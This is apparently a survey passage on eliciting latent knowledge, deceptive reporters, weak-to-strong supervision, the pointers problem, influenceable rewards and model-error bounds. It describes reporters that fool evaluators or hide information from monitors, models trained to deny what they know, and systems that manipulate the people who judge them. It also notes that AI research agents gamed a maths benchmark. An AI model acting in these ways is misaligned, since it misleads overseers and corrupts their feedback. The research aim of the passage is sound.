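With error-free labels ε is zero, and any difference in the penalty is enough. Otherwise the penalty has to outweigh the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to keep ε small. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that the person withdraws it. Developers could also search for the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers confusing questions, and recheck them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects label errors to remain a serious obstacle for sufficiently powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues think errors are more manageable than the tie between the two reporters, which remains even when ε is zero.

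### Better sensors and better labels

Installing more cameras makes tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera at once. They also dislike the idea of people having to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Another fix is to label cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the observers, and then writes the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to consider only numbers 7, 12 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training penalises it.

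The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets the operator's cases right because a person could still understand the operator's trick. It fails when a powerful system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The repair replaces a simulation of an ordinary person with a simulation of an ideal reasoner who draws perfect inferences from a human picture of the world.

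People could use AI assistants to learn more about the world, and so label harder cases, but this might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without safeguards, since otherwise developers might not use it. They compare AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a hypothetical system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. If so, by the time people had enough computation to understand one predictor, developers would have built stronger ones.

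A more speculative proposal, *imitative generalisation*, is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the picture that gives the best predictions might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, their inner workings might. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Penalising complexity should therefore favour the translator.

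This works if the predictor's model is small. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model, while the translator may grow with the predictor's model. Suppose the reporter has to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the definition of a person might be manageably short. If it uses molecules, the definition is longer, and with atoms or physical fields it is longer still. At some point, simulating the human may be simpler than translating.

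Penalising computation has a better chance. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to reconstruct a person's beliefs from the footage. But the penalty could favour the simulator if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking up almost anything means reading many of them, and a simulated person can answer the training questions with little computation. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than their others. A dataset full of difficult inferences might give the translator a lasting advantage, though they don't know how to build one.

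Another proposal is to train the reporter with a reward that favors answering from earlier steps in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that waits for it looks suspicious. But suppose a robber first loops the camera perfectly and later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the loop is running, it is certain what the evaluator will believe, but the diamond's fate is still open. A reporter rewarded for answering early will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

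Comparing answers across cases might also expose a human simulator. If it reports tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical case where the tampering is slightly better hidden, people can see that something is wrong. But a reporter could learn to give answers that are both believable and consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is always possible but don't claim to have proved it.

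### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, asked the public for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Each prize-winning proposal survived the counterexamples already on the list, so the Center had to find a new one to defeat it.

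Several entrants wanted to reward reporters for varied answers. A safe diamond and a stolen diamond behind a perfect fake produce the same footage, so the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. If training rewards answers that change with the predictor's internal state, it seems the translator should score higher.

A bad reporter can get the same reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number for a random-number generator. Suppose a person watching the footage would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond is safe. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a whole number from 1 to 10, then outputs "stolen" if the number is 1 and "safe" otherwise. Its answers vary with the predictor's state and each is believable given the footage, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

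Other entrants required the answers to be useful to a second AI system, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state, since random-looking answers would be hard to use. But a reporter can pass information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some proposals included ways to block the simple versions of this trick. The organisers could defeat those proposals only by assuming that a reporter could easily hide information in a consistent, believable story, and they gave them prizes.

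Sam Marks proposed that training could penalise sudden jumps in a reporter's answers between similar events. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows no sign of it. The theft hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator's answer suddenly flips. The proposal assumes that similar events have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the representation but describes a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

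### Whether the worst case is the right one

These counterexamples come from a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the method fails. In that world, the method produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer despite having the information to give a right one. One such world is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is coherent.

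Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works only while AI systems can't outsmart people may fail soon after they can, with little warning and before anyone has a replacement. Researchers also can't easily test for this failure in advance, because weak systems have no knowledge that people can't check. Rejecting a bad idea on paper also takes far less time than running an experiment.

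The objection is that a method only has to work with the systems developers train, not in every conceivable world. Real training might favour honest answers, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and reporting it may be the most natural thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, and note that many people who are optimistic about AI safety rely on it. They add that no real system will reason with one tidy Bayes net, although they doubt that messier reasoning would make honesty easier to train.

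The counterexamples show convincingly that error-free labels, even with most of the penalties above, do not guarantee an honest reporter. Christiano himself gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The counterexamples don't show how often training would produce the human simulator, and we would need experiments to learn whether it happens in nine runs out of ten or one in a thousand.

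### Early experiments on hidden knowledge

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into short computer programs. Each program begins with a list containing an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then alter the list, and three measurements check whether the result is as shiny as a diamond, is as hard as one, and prints "Diamond". A program can pass all three with no diamond in the list, for example by putting in a hard rock and rewriting the other two checks.

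A language model learned to predict the measurements. The researchers had 5,000 trusted examples, with measurements that were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fakes that passed every check. They tried to turn the model into a detector of real diamonds without using the true labels for the untrusted examples. They scored each detector by *AUROC*, here the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

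Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. One trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement often means that tampering only partly succeeded, and the same internal signs may appear when it succeeds completely. It is unclear how good the results were, because according to the paper's text no technique came close to a detector trained on the true labels, but according to its summary table four did.

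The other three datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. Some detectors trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so their training led them to score the fakes higher than the real successes. Another dataset tested whether the techniques could tell a correct program from one that merely passed its tests, and none closed much of the gap. The model predicted those test results poorly (0.77), which suggests that it contained little useful knowledge to extract.

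Mallen, Brumley and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

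The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe could have learned either what is true or what the model is about to say, since these are the same for Alice. The probes mostly learned what is true. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, which is an AUROC of roughly 0.79, compared with an untruthful floor of 0.53 and a truthful ceiling of 0.87. A separate method flagged Bob's answers as abnormal with an AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of untruthful behaviour.

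This supports the hope that models keep track of the truth even while they output something else, and that simple tools can find it. But the test was easier than the SmartVault, because Bob's rule for addition is wrong on easy sums as well as hard ones, so labels for easy questions already rule it out. Correct labels can't rule out a human simulator, which agrees with all of them. The paper also tested a well-known method called contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels and looks for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. When trained on everything, including Bob's questions, it recovered only 15% of the gap, so consistency alone was a poor guide to the truth.

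### Weak supervisors and strong students

If a model already knows the answer, even flawed labels might be enough to bring that knowledge out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Since nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, they used a small model in place of the human evaluator and a large model as the student.

They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those labels, and trained another copy of it on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

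PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, a ceiling of 90% and a student that reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered about 25% with the weakest supervisor, but nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, results were poor when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary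 RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also looked for the human simulator. With unlimited training data, a student should end up copying its supervisor completely. They saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student picked up the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, although finding that moment requires the true labels. The reward for confidence cut this loss to about 5 points.

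Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. This supports the view that real training tends to produce honest answers. But Burns and colleagues caution that their students may not have had a ready-made representation of a small model's errors. A superhuman model will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make people's mistakes easier to imitate. The students were also trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

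Later work has mostly confirmed that the effect exists and has limits. EleutherAI, the research group Mallen belonged to, tried a range of improvements and found that only a version of the confidence reward might help consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on how well a student can do, which depend on the supervisor's quality. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student then overfits to the supervisor's labels.

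In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project covered that April by the newsletter Import AI (2026). Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

This doesn't mean weak supervision is solved. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, both tiny by 2026 standards. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't extracted the model's own judgement well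 enough. The agents also cheated on the mathematics problems. They noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge.

More importantly for the SmartVault, the agents found a good way of learning from a weak supervisor because they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels. No such server exists for plans that nobody can check, so the method would have to carry over from problems with known answers, which is again the step from easy cases to hard ones.

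### What newer methods can extract

Since 2025, research has moved towards models that withhold or misstate information they have. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was for the investigator to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

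It may be easier to get the truth from models trained to keep a secret in a laboratory than from models that mislead people for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that censor certain topics. The methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers were letting the model continue a text outside its usual chat format, showing it a few examples first, and training it further on general examples of honesty. The strongest of these methods also worked on large models such as DeepSeek-R1. Asking the censored model to classify its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them.

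That is practical progress, and on models that nobody built for the experiment. But the researchers can tell which methods work because they can look up the facts on the subjects where a censored model departs from the truth. The same applies to *MechELK* (2026), which combines several tools for reading and altering a model's internal activity. It claims to find the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive, and counting those cases required knowing the right answers.

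Other proposals try to change how the model reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the main one leaves out, on the theory that a model has better access to its own internal states than an outside decoder does.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) deals most directly with imperfect labellers. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. After training, developers ask for the response that would suit an ideal evaluator, better than any used in training. Whether this works depends on what the model takes "ideal" to mean. If it extrapolates from hurried people to careful people to people who reason flawlessly from the footage, it will report what an ideal reasoner would believe, so it will still report a diamond when the fake is good enough.

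## Caring about things that no observation shows

Everyone agrees on what it would mean for the diamond to be in the vault, even if the camera can't prove it's there. Many of the things people care about are harder to define. A parent wants their child to be happy, but only sees smiles, tears and answers to "How was school?" The child's happiness is a *latent variable*, a quantity in the parent's picture of the world that the parent infers but never observes directly.

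John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values depend on latent variables, which are parts of a person's model of the world that they don't observe directly. He thinks this makes it hard even to define what an AI system should learn when it learns what people want.

### Wentworth's argument

People care about the state of the world, including parts they can't see. Someone can want strangers on another continent to be happy without ever meeting them. Nobody can observe the whole world or think it all through, so how good the world is by a person's values depends on many things that person will never know.

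People mostly care about things like people, trees and cars, rather than the light that reaches their eyes or the atoms that everything is made of. They had values long before anyone had heard of atoms. The mind infers people, trees and cars from raw sensation, so they are latent variables.

People also want the real thing and not just the belief that they have it. If someone wants their friends to be happy and an AI system only tricks them into thinking so, it hasn't given them what they wanted.

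But people can only express such a wish through their own world model, and a variable in that model may not match anything in the real world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI system should do.

A system that plans with the person's world model will predict as poorly as the person does, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The *pointers problem* is to work out what a person's latent variables refer to in the world or in another world model.

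Wentworth makes this precise by treating the person as an ideal decision-maker, who chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X is the set of variables in the person's world model, u(X) is how much they value each combination of those variables, and do(a) means they take action a. The expectation also comes from the person's model, because X is defined only there.

The earlier formula for a plan's true value used U(s), the worth of each world state *s*. To get U(s) from u(X), we need a rule for working out the values of the person's variables from the world state. The direct translator in the SmartVault example would need such a rule, and nobody has a general one.

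### The genocide that nobody notices

Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world level with a peaceful one. The person ranks another world far lower because reporters there have found the mass graves and the pictures show them.

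If we score these worlds 10, 10 and 0, the system could fit the scores with a rule that subtracts 10 points for news coverage of a genocide and nothing for the genocide itself. It would then rate silencing the reporters as highly as stopping the killing, and would do whichever was easier.

More pictures would help only if they showed the killing, and the system has no reason to pick those pictures unless it already treats killing as important. Lang and colleagues' proposed correction for partial observation doesn't remove this difficulty, because it starts from a list of possible states that the evaluator and the system share, and here we don't know what should be on that list.

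The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. To rank them well, the person would need enough brainpower and an accurate enough world model to predict the consequences correctly, as well as concepts that fit the actions. A medieval scholar asked to rank plans for genetic engineering would have lacked the concepts to understand them.

### Three ways a latent variable can fail

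A variable in the person's model may match nothing in the AI system's model. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) gives the example of depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no such condition, only a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. With five symptoms, the everyday model needs five links, one from depression to each symptom, while a model that links every pair of symptoms needs ten and is harder to keep in mind.

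Suppose the AI system uses the model with ten links, and a patient asks it to cure their depression. One treatment would remove two symptoms completely, and another would halve all five. The system may predict both results perfectly, but it has no variable for depression that it could use to judge which is better. If its goal is instead for the patient to believe they are cured, it can succeed by persuading them.

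A person may also never have computed the variable. People can make sensible choices without evaluating the whole world, because they only have to compare what their options would change. Suppose someone values their own happiness plus *w* times the happiness of strangers overseas. None of their choices so far has affected the strangers, so those choices don't show what *w* is. The AI system then finds a plan that adds 1 to the person's happiness and takes 3 from the strangers'. The plan is good if *w* is less than 1/3 and bad if it is more. The person has never thought about this, so the system would have to work out what they would conclude if they did.

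Finally, the data may not determine the variable's value. Wentworth mentions hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her missing brother is happy, and an AI system has no better evidence. The system could search public records or forge a cheerful postcard from him. The search might raise or lower her estimate, but if she reasons correctly, she should expect it to average 50%. The postcard would raise it to, say, 90%. Neither plan affects the brother, but a system that ranks plans by her later estimate will choose the forgery. Her ratings will never reveal the mistake if he never turns up.

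### Valuing the truth with only estimates to go on

Demski sees a conflict between people valuing the actual states of their latent variables and having access only to their own estimates of them. A variable may also have no actual state to estimate, since the mind may have invented it because it was useful for making predictions.

Demski's partial answer is to ask what the person being helped would accept. He imagines a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust her judgement of how depressed someone is over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. An AI system could likewise use concepts that people don't share, as long as they have good reason to believe that its estimates are accurate. Demski warns against rewarding the system for agreeing with people's estimates, because it could bring about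 that agreement by fooling them.

This shows that a system doesn't need to copy a person's world model. But people would trust the psychiatrist partly because her patients got better, which others could check. It is less clear what would justify the same trust in a system whose results nobody can check.

Demski also distinguishes the mismatch between world models from several related problems. One is that even a perfect model of a person would share that person's inability to evaluate complicated options, so somebody has to define what better judgment would mean for that person. Another is that developers can't write down everything people value, so they need a short instruction that leads a system to learn the rest.

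Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people value. Someone who takes an umbrella may be a good planner who wants to stay dry, or the worst possible planner, who wants to get wet. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second.

### Humans who serve ants

An AI system might also come up with plans that no human concept fits. Nobody can give a direct example of something humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy in which ants have made humans serve them. It presents seven short fictional memoirs by humans who each serve the ants under a different arrangement.

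| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies |
| Maximise the satisfaction they get from killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time but act as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
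| Give the ants information but never intervene | They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection |
| Act only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| Keep ant hills exactly as they are and protect them by any means | They fill other planets with laboratories, while the ants stay on Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues about what that is, and some ants end up travelling at close to the speed of light |

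These stories mostly support Wentworth's dilemma. Humans can't save the ants from the fungus if they stick to what ants understand, but if they go beyond it, they have no ant opinion to consult, because an ant can't want or reject travel at near light speed. Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what the ants would want in such cases, since an ant that understood the question would be a very different creature.

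An evaluator with narrow concepts can still recognize some bad outcomes. A dead colony is bad in the ants' own terms, whatever killed it, so they could ask humans to prevent dead colonies by any means. The humans who protect the ant hills do roughly this, and Conitzer grants that some people might find the result acceptable. He objects that the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, and that a whole universe ends up serving one species.

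The analogy also depends on AI systems being as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. But people have language and science, so a doctor can explain an infection to someone whose ancestors would have blamed a curse. Conitzer doubts that people could understand every important decision given enough time and help, partly because they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. This is weak evidence about judging plans, because physicists predict the results of quantum experiments very accurately without that intuition, and an evaluator may only need to understand a plan's results.

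### Whether the AI system already has the concept

One objection to Wentworth is that AI systems already understand people well. Someone who asks a chatbot for a kind way to turn down an invitation doesn't have to define kindness. Language models learn from human writing, and learning human concepts may be the easiest way to predict that writing. Wentworth himself expects some concepts to carry over to AI. For example, trees share a pattern found all over the Earth, so even an alien could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

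*Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea mathematically, giving conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's. It also argues that people and AI systems already share many concepts. But the guarantee assumes that both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. A more capable system would predict some things better than people can, and its concepts are most likely to differ from ours in those areas. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) also criticizes this line of work for having too few precisely worked examples.

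*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed translating between world models by mapping each state in the new model to a state in the old one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines translations between models of an evaluator's beliefs.

Even if a system has the right concept, training has to make it act on that concept. Suppose developers reward a system whenever an engineer approves its design for a power station. The system may have learned that the engineer wants a safe station, but training rewards any design the engineer approves, including one whose dangers only appear years later. The human simulator posed the same problem, and a comment below Demski's post argues that this problem arises with any feedback based only on a system's outputs.

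Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The success of chatbots suggests that pointing an AI at everyday concepts is easier than his claim implies, since a plain English request is often enough. We can't infer that such a request will also be enough for plans whose results nobody can check.

Another objection is that people don't have the single, complete ranking of worlds that Wentworth's ideal decision-maker has. They may be unable to say whether the monk's life is better than the libertine's. We can represent such a person as a committee whose members each rank all worlds, and count one world as better than another only if all the members agree. But each member's ranking still depends on latent variables, so the pointers problem remains.

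People's values may also change when they learn that their world model was wrong. Demski imagines people who explain honesty, hard work and not killing their relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values without the explanation, abandon them, or keep only some. Another comment on his post objects that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so they would go on protecting their family as before. This is probably true of most people, but Demski is concerned with people who wouldn't trust their own first reaction to the news. For them, even a perfect prediction of that reaction wouldn't settle whether an AI system should act on it.

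### Plans that change the evaluator

A plan can also change what the evaluator approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one. If it was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, it might also have learned to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

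They model this by letting the reward for an event depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories at each of H steps is worth

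−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Any system that plans more than two steps ahead and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find problems with all of them.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The system has even more reason to convert him, because his early objections don't count |
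| The person at the start | The system holds them to views they might have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not influence them | The system often can't do anything |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | The system may choose clickbait, and is less capable |
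| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become, all of whom must prefer the plan to inaction | The system often can't do anything |

Judging outcomes by what a person wanted at the start can still give a system reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

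They compare standard RLHF for language models to letting the person judge as they are at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them.

Demski suggests a system that always serves the person as they currently are, and changes its goals when the person changes. It would have no reason to turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he doesn't want that. But if Bob had already become one for some other reason, the system would help him stay one.

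Asking people what they want can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, and that they like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. It proposes that developers try to govern how people's preferences develop, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection. This doesn't settle whether the endorsement should come from the person before or after the change, and the converted Bob would probably endorse his conversion.

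*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it should ignore. To tell them apart, developers need to know why people's answers changed. They could give recent answers more weight if people have thought harder about the question, or treat the variation as noise if it is random.

Bob's ratings don't contain that information. If the system had given him piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, his ratings could be the same, and many people would approve of what it did. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right rule. They are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a general theory of whose approval counts, people often manage to help friends whose wishes are changing.

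## Why an imperfect world model ranks plans wrongly

Suppose an evaluator knows what they value, no plan can change their mind, and they see the whole of every result. They could still choose the wrong plan, because someone has to predict each plan's results first, and the predictions may be wrong.

In the earlier formula, only the sum for wrong prediction remains:

V̂(p) − V(p) = Σ [T̂(s|p) − T(s|p)] · U(s)

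This applies to a manager guessing how a reorganisation will turn out as much as to a learned simulator.

### Small errors add up

If a world model predicts each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it predicts every step correctly is 0.90 for a 10-step plan, 0.37 for a 100-step plan, and less than 0.01 for a 500-step plan.

This arithmetic can be too pessimistic. A model that is wrong about every step of one plan in 100, and right about all the others, also gets 99% of steps right, but its chance of getting a whole plan right doesn't fall as plans get longer. Many errors also make no difference to the plan's value. A model of the vault could misplace every speck of dust and still predict correctly that the diamond stays on its pedestal. And if the agent can react to what happens, it can correct for some errors along the way, as a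 driver who misses a turning can take the next one.

The *simulation lemma* is about value rather than exact prediction. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which studied agents that have to explore an unknown environment. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Rewards much more than *h* = 1/(1 − γ) steps away add little to the total, so *h* is called the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99, *h* is 100. The effective horizon is also the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect.

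Write δ for the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place at any single step. If the model gets the rewards themselves right, the lemma puts this limit on its error about any policy π:

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ δ · h(h − 1)

The total error can grow roughly with the square of the horizon because it builds up in two ways. After *t* steps, up to *t*δ of the probability can be on the wrong states, so the predicted reward at that step can be wrong by up to *t*δ. These errors then add up over the steps within the horizon.

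Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is too loose for long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh δ at every step, which eventually comes to more than all the probability there is. They proved a tighter limit, which with correct rewards comes to

δ · h(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

With δ = 0.01 the two limits are as follows.

| Effective horizon (and largest possible total reward) | Older limit on the error | Tight limit on the error |
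|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 500 | 2,495 | 417 |

Lobel and Parr also describe a case that reaches the tight limit. In the vault example, suppose the diamond is perfectly safe and earns 1 every night, but the model predicts a 1% chance each night of losing it for good. At a horizon of 100, the true value is 100 and the predicted value is about 50. Because the error can be this large, the formula can't be improved without assuming something more about the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently.

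Small errors of judgement do much less damage. If the predictions are perfect but the evaluator misjudges every state by 0.01, the total at a horizon of 100 is wrong by at most 1. A prediction error of the same size can cost 50. (This comparison only holds for small misjudgements. An evaluator who mistakes an empty vault for a full one is wrong by 1 every night.)

If only the final state matters, the error grows more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that after H steps the model has misplaced at most a fraction Hδ of the probability, capped at 1.

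We can't infer δ from a model's average accuracy, because δ describes the model's worst step and developers usually measure accuracy on existing data. A traffic model trained on ordinary commuting could have tiny errors on average and still be useless for a plan to drive across a park. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that weights the model's errors by how often the policy visits each state in the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version, with a separate term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. It gives the squared growth with the horizon as the reason some researchers let their models predict fewer than ten steps ahead.

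### Choosing the plan with the best forecast

The simulation lemma applies to one policy at a time. A planner compares many plans and returns the one with the highest predicted value, and this selection introduces a bias even if the model has none. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose 100 plans have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model predicts each value with an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so it is as likely to overrate a plan as to underrate it. On average, the plan with the highest predicted value has a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Choosing the highest prediction favors plans with large positive errors as well as plans with high true values, and the two contribute equally here because they vary by the same amount.

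The planner is still useful. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and the best of the 100 is worth about 2.5. The curse mainly affects anyone who relies on the 3.5 figure, for instance to decide whether acting is worth the risk.

Larger errors do more harm, as the averages in this table show.

| Plans compared | Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
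|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

If errors grow with the length of the plan, planning further ahead is like moving from the first row to the second. The chosen plans get worse even though their predicted results get better. Searching through more plans still improves the choice in this example, but also widens the gap between predicted and actual results.

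The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are worth the same, the chosen one turns out 0.85 worse than estimated, on average. If their true values are spaced 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, the shortfall is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally understated the curse for options that differ in value, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation mistake that they corrected in 2007.

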